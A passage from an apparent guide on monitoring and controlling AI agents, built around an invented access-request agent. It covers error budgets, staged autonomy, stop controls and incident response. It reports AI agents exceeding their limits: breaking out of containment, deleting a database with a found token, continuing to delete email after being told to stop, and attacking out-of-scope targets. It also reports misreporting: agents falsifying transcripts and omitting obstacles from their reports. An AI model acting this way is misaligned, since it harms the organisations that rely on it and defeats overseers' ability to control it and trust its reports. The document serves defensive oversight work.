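Sorting alerts by severity can reduce this work. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues used fixed rules to sort findings from 220 runs of an agent system that checked accounting documents. The rules sent 243 findings to people and the other 10,210 to automatic tracking. The documents were synthetic, and four of the five researchers work for the company Reins AI. Sorting is useful only if the rules classify serious findings correctly.

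In the same test, the researchers planted errors in some of the documents, but their monitors could not tell those runs from clean ones because faulty connections between the system's parts affected every run. They conclude that a team should start monitoring early but expect to have to find and repair such faults before it can detect individual errors.

### Cheap warning signs

Some useful signals cost almost nothing because the software already produces them. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, list several that agent platforms can report at each step, including attempts to break a rule and how quickly the agent is using up its budget. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and for steps that fail repeatedly. All of these signs can mislead:

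| Warning sign | What a rise may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | An attack, or an agent that has misunderstood its task | A new rule may be too strict; a fall may mean that the block has stopped working |
| Reviewers' overrides | The agent is making more mistakes | Reviewers may have changed their standards; a low rate may mean that they approve everything |
| Repeated loops | The agent is stuck | A lookup service may be down; an agent that is confidently wrong does not loop |
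| Cost per request | The agent is retrying, or doing work outside its task | Prices or case lengths may have changed; an agent that skips its checks becomes cheaper |
| Escalation rate | More requests are doubtful | Many new staff may have started; a fall may mean that the agent has become overconfident |

The company should investigate unusual falls as well as rises in the share of requests the agent sends to people. If the agent normally sends 30% and this drops to 15% after a model upgrade, the new model may be better, or it may state higher confidence without being more accurate. The company can use the audit sample to find out which.

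Sometimes the agent or its tools fail without producing any of these signs. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes "silent tool degradation" as one of seven problems that ordinary measures such as accuracy, response time and error rate can miss. At the company, the service that looks up people's jobs might start returning last month's records. The agent would then follow the access rules correctly but grant the wrong roles, and no log would show an error.

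A more elaborate monitor can also miss failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested one on 2,823 agent runs, 770 of them by live agents using real tools. The monitor looked for unusual patterns in what the agent wrote, which tools it called and how long each step took. It missed runs in which the agent quietly gave up, but a trivial check on whether the task was complete caught all seven of these. The company could likewise check that every request ends in a grant, a refusal or a question within a day. The study also found that normal behaviour is very specific to each set-up, so the company would probably have to retrain such a monitor after every significant change.

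A monitor that raises no alerts may be broken. Telukunta and colleagues recommend drills in which staff introduce faults to see whether the safeguards respond. Once a month, for instance, a staff member could submit a request designed to make the agent ask for administrator rights, then confirm that the access system refused, the log recorded the attempt and an alert reached the right person.

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should also receive the same monitoring results as the team. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that people could hide failures by using a low-compute detector to find failing runs and drop them.

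### Evidence from live systems

There is little published evidence on how well organisations detect agent failures in production. The largest study is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers the cloud services that AI models run on. Its data are fairly old, drawn from incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. Automatic monitors found the rest.

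False alarms were also more common from the monitors for AI services, making up 11.0% of the incidents they raised compared with 3.8% elsewhere. That is still far below the 96% in the invented example, probably because many of these monitors have an easier task. One of them raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. An alarm based on a rate is much less likely to be false than one based on a judgement about a single call, but it is raised only after many calls have failed.

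Wrong output was harder to detect than outages. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, the service returned no error, but the result was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these cases. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the difference. Monitoring has probably improved since 2024.

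Two more recent cases at Anthropic suggest that the problem remains. In one, users began to complain in early August 2025, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August and found three infrastructure bugs, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

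In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained about its quality for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Three separate changes to the product caused the problem, and the model had not changed. Anthropic writes that each change affected a different part of its traffic at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problem through its staff's own use of the tool or through its tests.

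The invented company could miss a change in the same way. Suppose 5% of requests come from a newly merged department, and the agent's failure rate on them jumps from 2% to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 3.4%, so the weekly alarm would probably not go off for the first week or two. The company should also break down its audit results by department, type of request and model version, even though each group will contain few cases.

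The breakouts of July 2026 are the closest thing to field evidence on harmful actions by agents. The alert at the UK AI Security Institute came from general security monitoring, so ordinary network monitoring can catch an agent when monitoring the agent itself has failed to. Neither incident shows how often this would work.

Rabanser and colleagues list which warning signals to use as an open research question. They also note that an agent monitoring another agent has the same reliability problems, while fixed rules are dependable but catch few new kinds of failure.

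People are the first to notice many failures, so the company should make it easy for staff to report a wrong decision and attach the full record of the request to each report. These reports will mostly be about refusals, because people rarely complain about having too much access. The random audit sample will therefore probably remain the company's main source of evidence about access that was wrongly granted.

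## Widening or narrowing what a tool may do alone

The audit sample gives the invented company an estimate of how often its agent is wrong. The company has to decide whether to give the agent more freedom, less or the same. If managers decide this case by case, the answer may depend on how busy the help desk is that week. To avoid this, the company can set an error budget, which is the number of failures that a stated reliability target allows over a period. Everyone involved agrees in advance what will happen when the tool has used it up.

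### Google's error budgets

Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company evaluates developers on how quickly they release features and reliability engineers on how well the service stays up. The two groups therefore tend to disagree about how much testing a release needs.

Product managers set a reliability target for the quarter, and a monitoring system measures the service's actual reliability. The number of failures the target allows is called the error budget. For example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% can fail on 250 of them. Developers can keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. When it runs out, releases stop for a while and the team works on reliability. A team can also slow its releases, or reverse recent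 ones, when the budget is nearly gone. Developers have a reason to be careful, because exceeding the budget would delay their next launch. Google notes that error budgets work only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a sample of such a rule for a game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must investigate it and address the cause. Disagreements about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

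Stopping releases is an effective remedy for outages because changes cause roughly 70% of them, according to Thurgood. The equivalent remedy for an agent is to return decisions to people, which may or may not reduce errors.

### From releases to autonomy

Telukunta and colleagues apply the idea to agents in their CASE framework, published in August 2026. They calculate the budget from the number of decisions an agent makes:

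budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

The organisation then widens what the agent may do alone while plenty of the budget remains, moves decisions back towards human review as the budget runs down, and stops all expansion when it is gone. The only mathematical condition is that a larger remaining budget never gives the agent less autonomy. Each organisation has to decide how much autonomy to withdraw, and when.

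The paper proposes this rule but doesn't test it. Its three studies classify 62 incidents, the features of 22 software tools and the practices of 35 public deployments. None compares agents managed under an error budget with agents managed another way. The researchers write that they have run every mechanism in the framework at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, but they publish no results for this one. They also found no established example elsewhere. On their five-level scale, adjusting autonomy by error budget belongs to the top level, and all 35 deployments scored at the lowest. They counted undocumented practices as absent, so some companies may be doing this privately.

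The case for the rule therefore rests on Google's experience with software releases and on the argument that the two situations are similar. They differ in one respect. Google treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because a service that greatly exceeds its target has missed chances to release features. A security team should treat its reliability target only as a minimum, because if the company's agent makes fewer errors than the budget allows, fewer people have access they should not have. The company has no need to use up the rest of the budget.

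### Four stages

In a notice about the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It does not specify how much evidence is enough. The invented company could use these stages and tests:

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move up | Trigger to move down |
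|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Staff decide each request themselves; the agent records what it would have done | Measured failure rate is acceptable; the access system refuses every forbidden action in tests | Not applicable, because the agent changes nothing |
| Approve | The agent acts only after a person approves | Review threshold passes on fresh labelled cases; staff catch enough planted errors; audits and alarms are running | More errors than at the previous stage, or any action without approval |
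| Review doubtful cases | The agent's other decisions stand | Even a pessimistic estimate of errors fits the budget, with room for those that expansion would add | The weekly alarm sounds, or the budget is clearly overspent |
| Expand | The company adds one department or type of request at a time | The same evidence again for each addition | Too many errors in the new work, which then returns to approval |

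At the "propose" stage, staff should not see the agent's answer before they decide. Their decisions then serve as labels with little extra work, and someone needs to look again only at the requests where staff and agent disagree. Reviewing only disagreements misses cases where both make the same mistake, so the company should also recheck a random sample of the requests where they agree.

The "approve" stage is the easiest to misread, because a high approval rate can mean either that the tool is reliable or that staff have stopped checking. This stage also requires a person to review every request, so the company could keep it short or apply it to only some requests.

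Different kinds of request can be at different stages. The company might let the agent decide requests for standard roles, require approval for sensitive finance roles, and keep requests for administrator rights at the "propose" stage permanently. OpenAI and the six agencies disagree about how sensitive an agent's work may become, but both recommend expanding that work in steps.

### The company's budget in practice

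A 97% target on 2,000 requests a week allows 60 errors, or 240 over four weeks. The company expects 58 errors a week, two below the limit. Of these, 28 are among the 1,400 decisions that nobody reviews and 30 are among the 600 that staff review.

Suppose the company lowered its review threshold so that the agent settled another 100 requests a week, and the agent was right on 92% of them. It would make eight errors where staff, at 95%, would have made five. The total would rise to 61, which is over the target, and the change would save less than seven hours of review. The company therefore can't let the agent settle these extra requests alone and still meet the target until the agent or its reviewers improve.

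If the error rate among unreviewed decisions rises from 2% to 5%, those decisions produce 70 errors a week instead of 28. With the 30 from reviewed requests, the total is 100 a week, and a fresh four-week budget of 240 would be used up in 2.4 weeks. A rolling window like Thurgood's would show the problem sooner. Three normal weeks and one bad one add up to 274 errors, so the company would be over budget after the first bad week. Even after a repair, the total would stay above 240 until every bad week had left the window.

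Returning the agent's work to staff helps only if staff make fewer errors than the agent on the same requests. If both are wrong 5% of the time, having staff review the other 1,400 decisions would take another 93 hours a week and still leave about 70 errors. Staff would probably be right more than 95% of the time on these requests, which are easier than the doubtful ones they usually see. The company can measure staff accuracy during the "propose" stage, before relying on it.

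Returning only the work that has gone wrong is usually better. Suppose 45 of the 70 errors come from a group of 140 requests a week, such as those from a newly merged department. Sending that group to staff would take a little over nine hours and cut its errors from 45 to about seven. The weekly total would fall from 100 errors to 62, still slightly over the target but manageable while the company looks for the cause. If the errors began with a change to the model or its instructions, reversing that change may fix them without any extra review.

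### Acting on an estimate

Google's monitoring can count failed requests directly, but the company has to estimate the agent's wrong decisions because it knows only about those in its weekly audit sample of 200 decisions. Each error in the sample represents seven among all unreviewed decisions.

After four normal weeks of audits, with about 16 errors in the sample, the company can estimate only that unreviewed decisions contain between 17 and 45 errors a week. Adding the 30 a week from reviewed requests, and treating that number as known, gives a four-week total of 188 to 300 errors. The budget of 240 is near the middle of that range, so the company can't be sure whether it has met its target.

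Small changes in the sample can also make the agent appear to exceed its budget. With 18 errors instead of 16, the estimated total is 246. Even with an unchanged agent, this would happen in about a third of four-week periods. A rule that took work away from the agent every time would disrupt the help desk needlessly, and people would soon ignore it.

The company can deal with this by requiring different evidence for different decisions:

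- **To widen the agent's freedom,** the upper end of the estimated range must fit the budget. If better instructions halved the error rate among unreviewed decisions to 1%, the company might find 24 errors in 12 weeks of audits. The upper limit would be about 1.5%, or 21 errors a week. With the 30 from reviewed requests, that makes 51, which leaves room for a small expansion.
- **If the estimate is slightly over budget,** the company freezes any expansion and checks a larger sample.
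- **To narrow the agent's freedom,** the weekly alarm is enough. A false alarm costs some extra review, which is much cheaper than several weeks of wrong access.

### Severe failures need a separate rule

Telukunta and colleagues count policy breaches and actions outside an agent's permitted scope in the same budget as ordinary failures. Under this scheme, the company's agent could give an attacker administrator rights without exceeding its monthly budget.

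Google recognises this problem in its own services. If a contacts app sometimes fails to load profile pictures, that is a nuisance that should be fixed quickly, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down.

The company therefore needs a stop rule for severe failures that does not depend on the budget. If the agent is confirmed to have wrongly granted administrator rights even once, the company should suspend its power to grant any access until someone has found the cause. An attempt that the access system blocks is less urgent, but several in a week would justify requiring approval for every action again.

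A good record on ordinary requests should not be grounds for giving the agent more power over actions that could cause severe harm. A track record can justify wider permissions when the relevant failures are common enough to count, but severe failures are too rare for any realistic trial to show that the agent can safely grant administrator rights.

Many ordinary errors with one cause also deserve attention, even if the total stays within budget. Under Thurgood's 20% rule, the company would investigate any single cause of more than 48 errors in four weeks, such as a misread rule that gave a whole intake of new employees the wrong role.

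### Pressure to relax the target

When a budget runs out, lowering the target is often easier than fixing the tool. If the company lowered its target from 97% to 95%, its budget would rise from 60 errors a week to 100. Even with the failure in the example, the tool would then exactly meet its target, but just as many people would have the wrong access.

Google allows teams to loosen a target when it prevents them from launching new features, which can be sensible because some targets are stricter than users need. But a team that has just exceeded its error budget is badly placed to judge this, so the company deploying the agent could allow changes only at a scheduled review, with a written reason and the agreement of someone who does not run the agent. Thurgood's sample policy is due for review a year after its approval.

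A team can also get around a target without changing it, by classifying errors as something else. Thurgood requires work on reliability if miscategorised errors hid a missed target. The company should count errors caused by the vendor's model, even though nobody on the team made them, because the wrong access is the same whoever caused it. At Google, a network outage counts against a service's error budget even though the service's developers did not cause it.

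The people who check the audit sample should not report to the manager who wants to let the agent do more on its own. Otherwise, each error they find counts against a project their manager supports.

Rules of this kind also fail if the company does not have enough staff time to follow them. A policy that sends all 2,000 requests back to staff requires 93 more hours of review a week than the company normally provides. Managers would probably keep the agent running and look for an exception. The company should decide in advance which requests it would return to staff first, which could wait, and who would review them.

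### When the model changes

A company decides what an agent may do alone by testing and auditing it with a particular model, set of instructions and tools. When one of these changes, the test results and audits describe a system that the company no longer uses.

A company that wanted 12 weeks of audits before letting its agent do more alone could find a newer model on offer before the audits were finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and announced its successor about eleven weeks later, in November, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

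A newer model can be less safe than an older one in some respects. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated security tests at the UK AI Security Institute with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In these tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

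OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, also run without the usual safeguards. Astra never exceeded its authority, while Sol did so in 48% of cases. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra triggered warnings for searching for credentials more often than Sol, and the agent at PocketOS found the token it used to delete the database through such a search.

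The results can differ because the tests put the models in different situations. The models may also have recognised that a test was simulated, which Souly and colleagues consider the main limitation of their results. Neither set of tests resembles access requests closely enough for the company to know which model would suit its agent better. Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

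Later versions can also change in ways that an accuracy score would not show. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Reviewers at the company who relied on the agent's summaries might then approve requests they would previously have questioned.

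The company also has to retest its hard limits, because a more capable model may find a way past one that stopped its predecessor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated, well-defended network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had their safeguards switched off and were trying to break in, so the result is little evidence of how often an access agent would try.

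Before a new version of the tool makes any decisions, the company should run it on the labelled requests, check that the review threshold still works, and repeat the prompt injection tests. The new version can then propose decisions for a week or two while the old one continues to make them. Staff need to examine only the requests on which the two versions disagree, plus a small sample of the rest.

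The next step is a limited release, often called a canary, in which the new version handles a small share of real work. The company could give it 10% of requests, chosen at random to make the comparison fair. About 140 of its decisions a week would stand without review, and auditors could check all of them in just over nine hours.

If the new version is wrong on 5% of those decisions, it will make about 14 errors in two weeks, instead of the 140 it would make if it handled all the work. A rule to stop the release at ten errors would have about a 90% chance of stopping this version within the two weeks. It would wrongly stop a version whose error rate was still 2% about 6% of the time.

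If the new version fails, the company needs to return to the old one quickly. Telukunta and colleagues recommend reverting an agent's code, prompts and policies together, because an old model with new instructions is another untested combination. The company can do this only if the vendor still offers the old model.

### What to ask the vendor

Version pinning means that the customer keeps using one exact version until it chooses to change. Before the company relies on a vendor's model, it should ask:

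- Can it pin an exact version, and does this also fix the vendor's own instructions, filters and default settings?
- How much notice will the vendor give before it changes or withdraws a version?
- Can the company run the old and new versions side by side during that time, and go back if the new one fails?
- Does every response identify the version that produced it, so that the company can record it in its logs?
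- Which changes might the vendor make without notice, such as urgent security fixes, and how soon afterwards will it tell customers?
- Will the vendor report known declines in performance as well as improvements?

The tests, the trial alongside the old version and the limited release would take the company at least five weeks, so it should ask for at least two months' notice. It should put the answers in the contract, because a sales representative's assurance does not guarantee that an old model will stay available.

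A pinned version keeps its known weaknesses, and a newer one may resist prompt injection much better. The company should therefore use the notice period to test the new version, not to postpone the change.

Some vendors may not let a company pin the model version. The company could then run a fixed set of test requests every night and investigate when the answers change more than they usually do between runs. It should also give an agent less freedom if its model version isn't pinned, because the company may learn of a change only after the agent has started making decisions with the new model.

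## Stopping a tool, undoing damage and resuming

When errors rise slowly, it is reasonable to return some decisions to staff, but a sudden failure may require stopping the agent altogether. In an invented case, the company updates its agent at 10 pm, and the update matches some job titles with the wrong roles. Working through a queue of requests overnight, the agent wrongly grants 90 standard roles. At 8 am, a finance manager sees unfamiliar names on a folder and calls the security team.

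The team has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials, find any other tools that relied on its decisions, and restore people's correct access. The team should decide whether to restart the agent only after completing these steps.

### Stopping the work and revoking access

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may not cancel a token that another service has already received, and revoking a credential does not end work already under way. If the company's agent has sent the access system a batch of 20 access grants, the batch will keep running after the agent is shut down. If the team only revokes the agent's key, the agent can keep telling people that they have new access, or look for another key, as the agent at PocketOS did.

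Revoked tokens can keep working because many services check only that a token is genuine and unexpired, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. A token issued for an hour may therefore work for the rest of that hour. Short lifetimes limit this problem. The team can also block the agent's account in the access system, which should take effect whatever tokens the agent holds. The team should then try the old credentials to confirm that the system refuses them.

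OpenAI recommends removing only the narrowest affected permission so that useful work can continue. The company using the agent could stop it from granting roles but let it keep answering questions. This requires the team to know what has gone wrong, which it doesn't at 8 am, so a full stop is safer. If an agent keeps an essential service running, a full stop might do more harm than the fault, so the company should decide in advance whether to restrict each agent or stop it completely.

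Stopping can also leave work half finished. The team should list the requests in progress and complete or reverse each one by hand.

### Why a typed instruction is not a stop control

A message telling an agent to stop is an advisory check, because it works only if the model acts on it. The agent may not read the message until its current action finishes, and any helper agents it has started may never receive the message. In the OpenClaw incident, the agent kept deleting email after its owner told it to stop.

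IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI found its model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs and changed the training to address this. Better training makes a model more likely to follow typed instructions but cannot guarantee that it will.

A stop control has to work without the model's cooperation. For example, a switch could end the agent's process, close its queue and make the access system reject its account. Any on-call staff member should be able to use it without a manager's approval, because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a long delay.

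### Finding and reversing the wrong grants

To find the wrong grants, the team searches the access system's log for every role that the agent's account granted after 10 pm. Suppose there are 140. The team uses the agent's own log to find which request led to each grant and to confirm that the new version made the decision. It then compares each grant with the list of roles for that person's job, using a copy from before the update because the faulty list would make all 140 grants look correct. After people check the unclear cases, such as staff with two posts, the team has identified 90 wrong grants.

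The team should also look for wrong refusals, which leave no trace in the list of grants.

Other tools may have acted on the 90 roles before anyone noticed. One might have created accounts in the finance software for everyone with a finance role, and those accounts could remain after the role is withdrawn. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a similar risk in a hypothetical case where agents accept another agent's false output as true and pass the error on. The team can search other systems' logs for the 90 names and request numbers. If the agent keeps a memory of past decisions, the team must remove the wrong ones, or the agent may later treat them as precedents.

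Restoring last night's backup of the whole access system would be quick but would erase legitimate changes made since then. Reversing each grant separately is safer, and a script can do it in minutes once a person has checked the list. The script needs a record of what access each person had before, because someone may already have held the role for a good reason. A manager may also have properly approved one of the roles since the update.

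Withdrawing a role may not close a session that is already open, so the team should also log the 90 people out of the affected systems. Finally, it should check everyone's access in the access system to confirm that the changes worked.

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return it to known good behaviour. Restoring an earlier version helps prevent more errors, but it does not withdraw the 90 roles.

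The company cannot undo the disclosure once someone has read the data. Suppose the folders' logs show that 12 of the 90 people opened files and three downloaded copies. The company can ask the three to delete their copies, but it cannot fully verify that they have. It can sometimes make the disclosed information useless, for example by changing a password that appeared in a file. If there is no record of who opened what, the company has to assume that any of the 90 people may have read the files.

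### Severity and near misses

OpenAI recommends basing an incident's severity on its completed effect and on the harm still possible. This means asking what changed, what remains active and whether other deployments may be exposed. The company could use these invented levels:

| Level | Completed effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | None, because a limit or a person blocked the action | The access system refuses to grant administrator rights |
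| Minor | A change that the company reversed before anyone used it | A wrong role that nobody used |
| Serious | Exposure of sensitive data, or many wrong changes | The 90 roles, once people had opened files |
| Severe | Large or irreversible harm | A wrong grant of administrator rights |

The team should treat the 90 roles as serious until it has checked the folders' logs, because it cannot yet rule out a disclosure. The company's error budget policy also requires an investigation when a single cause produces 48 errors, and the 90 roles far exceed that threshold.

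OpenAI's definition of an incident includes failures that could plausibly have had an effect but didn't. The company should therefore record each blocked attempt, which limit stopped it, and whether another limit would have stopped it if the first had failed. An attempt that only one limit would have stopped deserves a prompt investigation.

Near misses are usually more common than severe failures, so they give the company more to learn from. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. An organisation that uses agents but doesn't build them can do the same, although it may need the vendor's help to find out why the model acted as it did.

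### Practising the response

OpenAI advises running response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For a simpler drill, the company could have a test version of the agent grant a dummy role, which opens nothing, to ten test accounts. The staff on call should not know when it will happen. The company should measure four times:

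| Time to | Clock starts | Clock stops | Overnight case (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At the first wrong action | When someone who can respond learns of it | 10 hours |
| Stop | When that person learns of it | At the agent's last action in the affected system's log | 6 minutes |
| Revoke | When that person learns of it | When every old credential fails in a test | 25 minutes |
| Restore | When that person learns of it | When the team has reversed and checked every change | 4 hours |

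The agent wrongly granted about nine roles an hour. Noticing the error after one hour would have prevented about 81 of the 90 wrong grants, while stopping the agent three minutes sooner would have prevented fewer than one. The company should therefore work on detecting errors sooner. Its weekly audit is too slow, and a cap set for 400 requests a day would not stop 90 bad ones. An alarm that compares how often each role is granted with the usual rate might have gone off within an hour or two.

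The Hugging Face incident took much longer to notice. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that started the investigation came 11 days later, on 19 July.

At least one drill should take place at night, without the person who knows the agent best. If a vendor hosts the agent, the drill should also test whether the company can stop it without waiting for the vendor's support desk.

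### Agents repairing their own errors

Much of this work would be unnecessary if agents could reliably fix their own mistakes, but the best evidence so far suggests that they rarely can. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, November 2026) tested 12 models on errors that agents had made on their own in three existing benchmarks, which covered customer service, changing records through software commands, and using personal apps. Many of the errors gave no warning. For instance, an agent that switched on roaming for the wrong phone line received a message that the action had succeeded.

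The researchers saved the state of the simulated system just after each of 129 errors, then had different models continue from there. They tested each model with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of that action, and with a repair plan, for a total of 5,760 runs. To recover fully, an agent had to correct the error, avoid damaging other protected data and finish the original task. Where there was a simulated customer, the agent also had to meet the customer's goal, follow policy, mention the error and make no false claims.

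| Help given | All models: corrected | All models: fully recovered | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected | GPT-6.1 Sol: fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of the 12, but it ran on only two of the three benchmarks. Telling a model that it had made an error, or even where the error was, hardly helped.

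Some of the errors had no possible fix, so these rates partly reflect the choice of cases. The researchers had shown in advance that 57 of the errors could be fixed by fixing them themselves. On the 37 of these that GPT-6.1 Sol attempted, it still fully recovered only 54% of the time with a repair plan. Twelve of the 57 went uncorrected by every model in every run.

A tool can complete its task without correcting an earlier error. Of 84 runs that completed their task in the personal apps, 40 left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments. In one benchmark, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected an error with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

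Dokme and colleagues ran each combination of model, error and help only once in the main study. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and the other two came from OpenAI, so other leading models might do better. The agents also usually continued from another model's work. Still, the results are poor enough that a company should not rely on self-repair without testing it.

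The company should bar its agent from repairing its own errors in these cases:

- Nobody yet knows the cause. The agent may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the error.
- An attacker may have influenced the agent.
- The failure is severe, or a mistaken repair could do irreversible harm.
- The repair needs wider access than the original task. The PocketOS deletion began as an attempt to fix a credential problem.
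- The repair would change logs or other evidence.

Self-repair is more reasonable for a single reversible change, if people have written the repair plan and the affected system can confirm the result. After the faulty update, the agent could help draft the list of wrong grants, but people should check it and an ordinary script should make the changes. OpenAI similarly recommends limiting automated responses to containment actions that people have approved in advance.

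### Investigating from the logs

Finding out what an agent did can take much longer than stopping it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, OpenAI was still investigating its agents' activity in late September 2026, two months after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. One source estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of unwanted behaviour by mid-September, and the number was rising as staff searched the logs. OpenAI said the review would take months. Outside researchers had found many of the incidents, and in several cases OpenAI had not noticed the behaviour for months.

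OpenAI described most of the cases found so far as low severity, Mint reports, but the count has continued to grow. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes Reuters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and cited 80 incidents.

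METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows why such logs are hard to use. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators could not check everything.

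The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' containers had been reset. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts by showing a different command in place of the one they ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out better-hidden tampering.

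Few companies will face an investigation of this size, but the same weaknesses would hinder a smaller one. The company should record the exact time of every action, using the same clock across systems, and immediately send each entry to storage that the agent cannot change. It should also test that no entries disappear when the agent restarts. The agent makes 20,000 tool calls a week, or about a million a year. People could not read that many transcripts, but software can quickly search that many structured entries.

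The company plans to delete the full text of requests after 30 days. This protects privacy, but the text would be gone if an incident were discovered three months after it happened. The structured entries, kept for a year, would still show who received access. Once an investigation begins, the company should suspend deletion of the relevant records.

### Who must be told

Much of the recent law on AI incidents applies to the companies that build models. California, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. An organisation that only uses such a model does not have this duty, but other laws may require it to report the same event.

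Data protection law is the most likely to apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), accidental disclosure of personal data counts as a breach. An organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, and keep a record of every breach. The European Commission proposed looser rules in November 2025, including a 96-hour deadline, so an organisation should check the current text.

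The company would probably have to notify the regulator if the 12 people in the example opened salary records, but there may be no personal data breach if they saw only sales forecasts. The company therefore needs to know within three days what the files contained and who opened them.

Other reporting duties depend on the organisation. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators in sectors such as energy, health and transport must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must generally disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. US states have their own breach laws, many of which cover only certain kinds of data. An organisation that handles data for customers usually also has to tell them about an incident.

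The EU AI Act adds duties for organisations that use AI in ways it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. If such an organisation identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of such an incident, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

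These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The access agent probably falls outside the high-risk uses, because those listed for employment cover decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and the monitoring of performance.

The company should keep a list of security contacts at its vendors, customers and regulators, and check it during drills, so that notifications reach someone who can act. According to Reuters, Australia's prime minister told reporters that OpenAI had discovered in August that its agents had broken into a government health data portal, but disclosed this only on 10 September, in an email to a general government inbox.

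### What must be shown before restart

While the agent is stopped, handling each day's 400 requests by hand would take nearly 27 hours of staff time, at four minutes per request. Managers will want to restart the agent quickly, so the company should write the conditions for restarting it beforehand and give the decision to someone who does not run it.

Restarting after a partial repair is dangerous, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Early that month, its agents caused an outage in the internal service they used to install software. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders of the response did not understand why this mattered. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents regained internet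 access by another route.

Before the company restarts its agent, the team should be able to show that:

- it can reproduce the fault with the updated version and make it disappear with the repaired one;
- it has reversed every wrong grant or recorded why it cannot, and has checked the other tools that relied on them;
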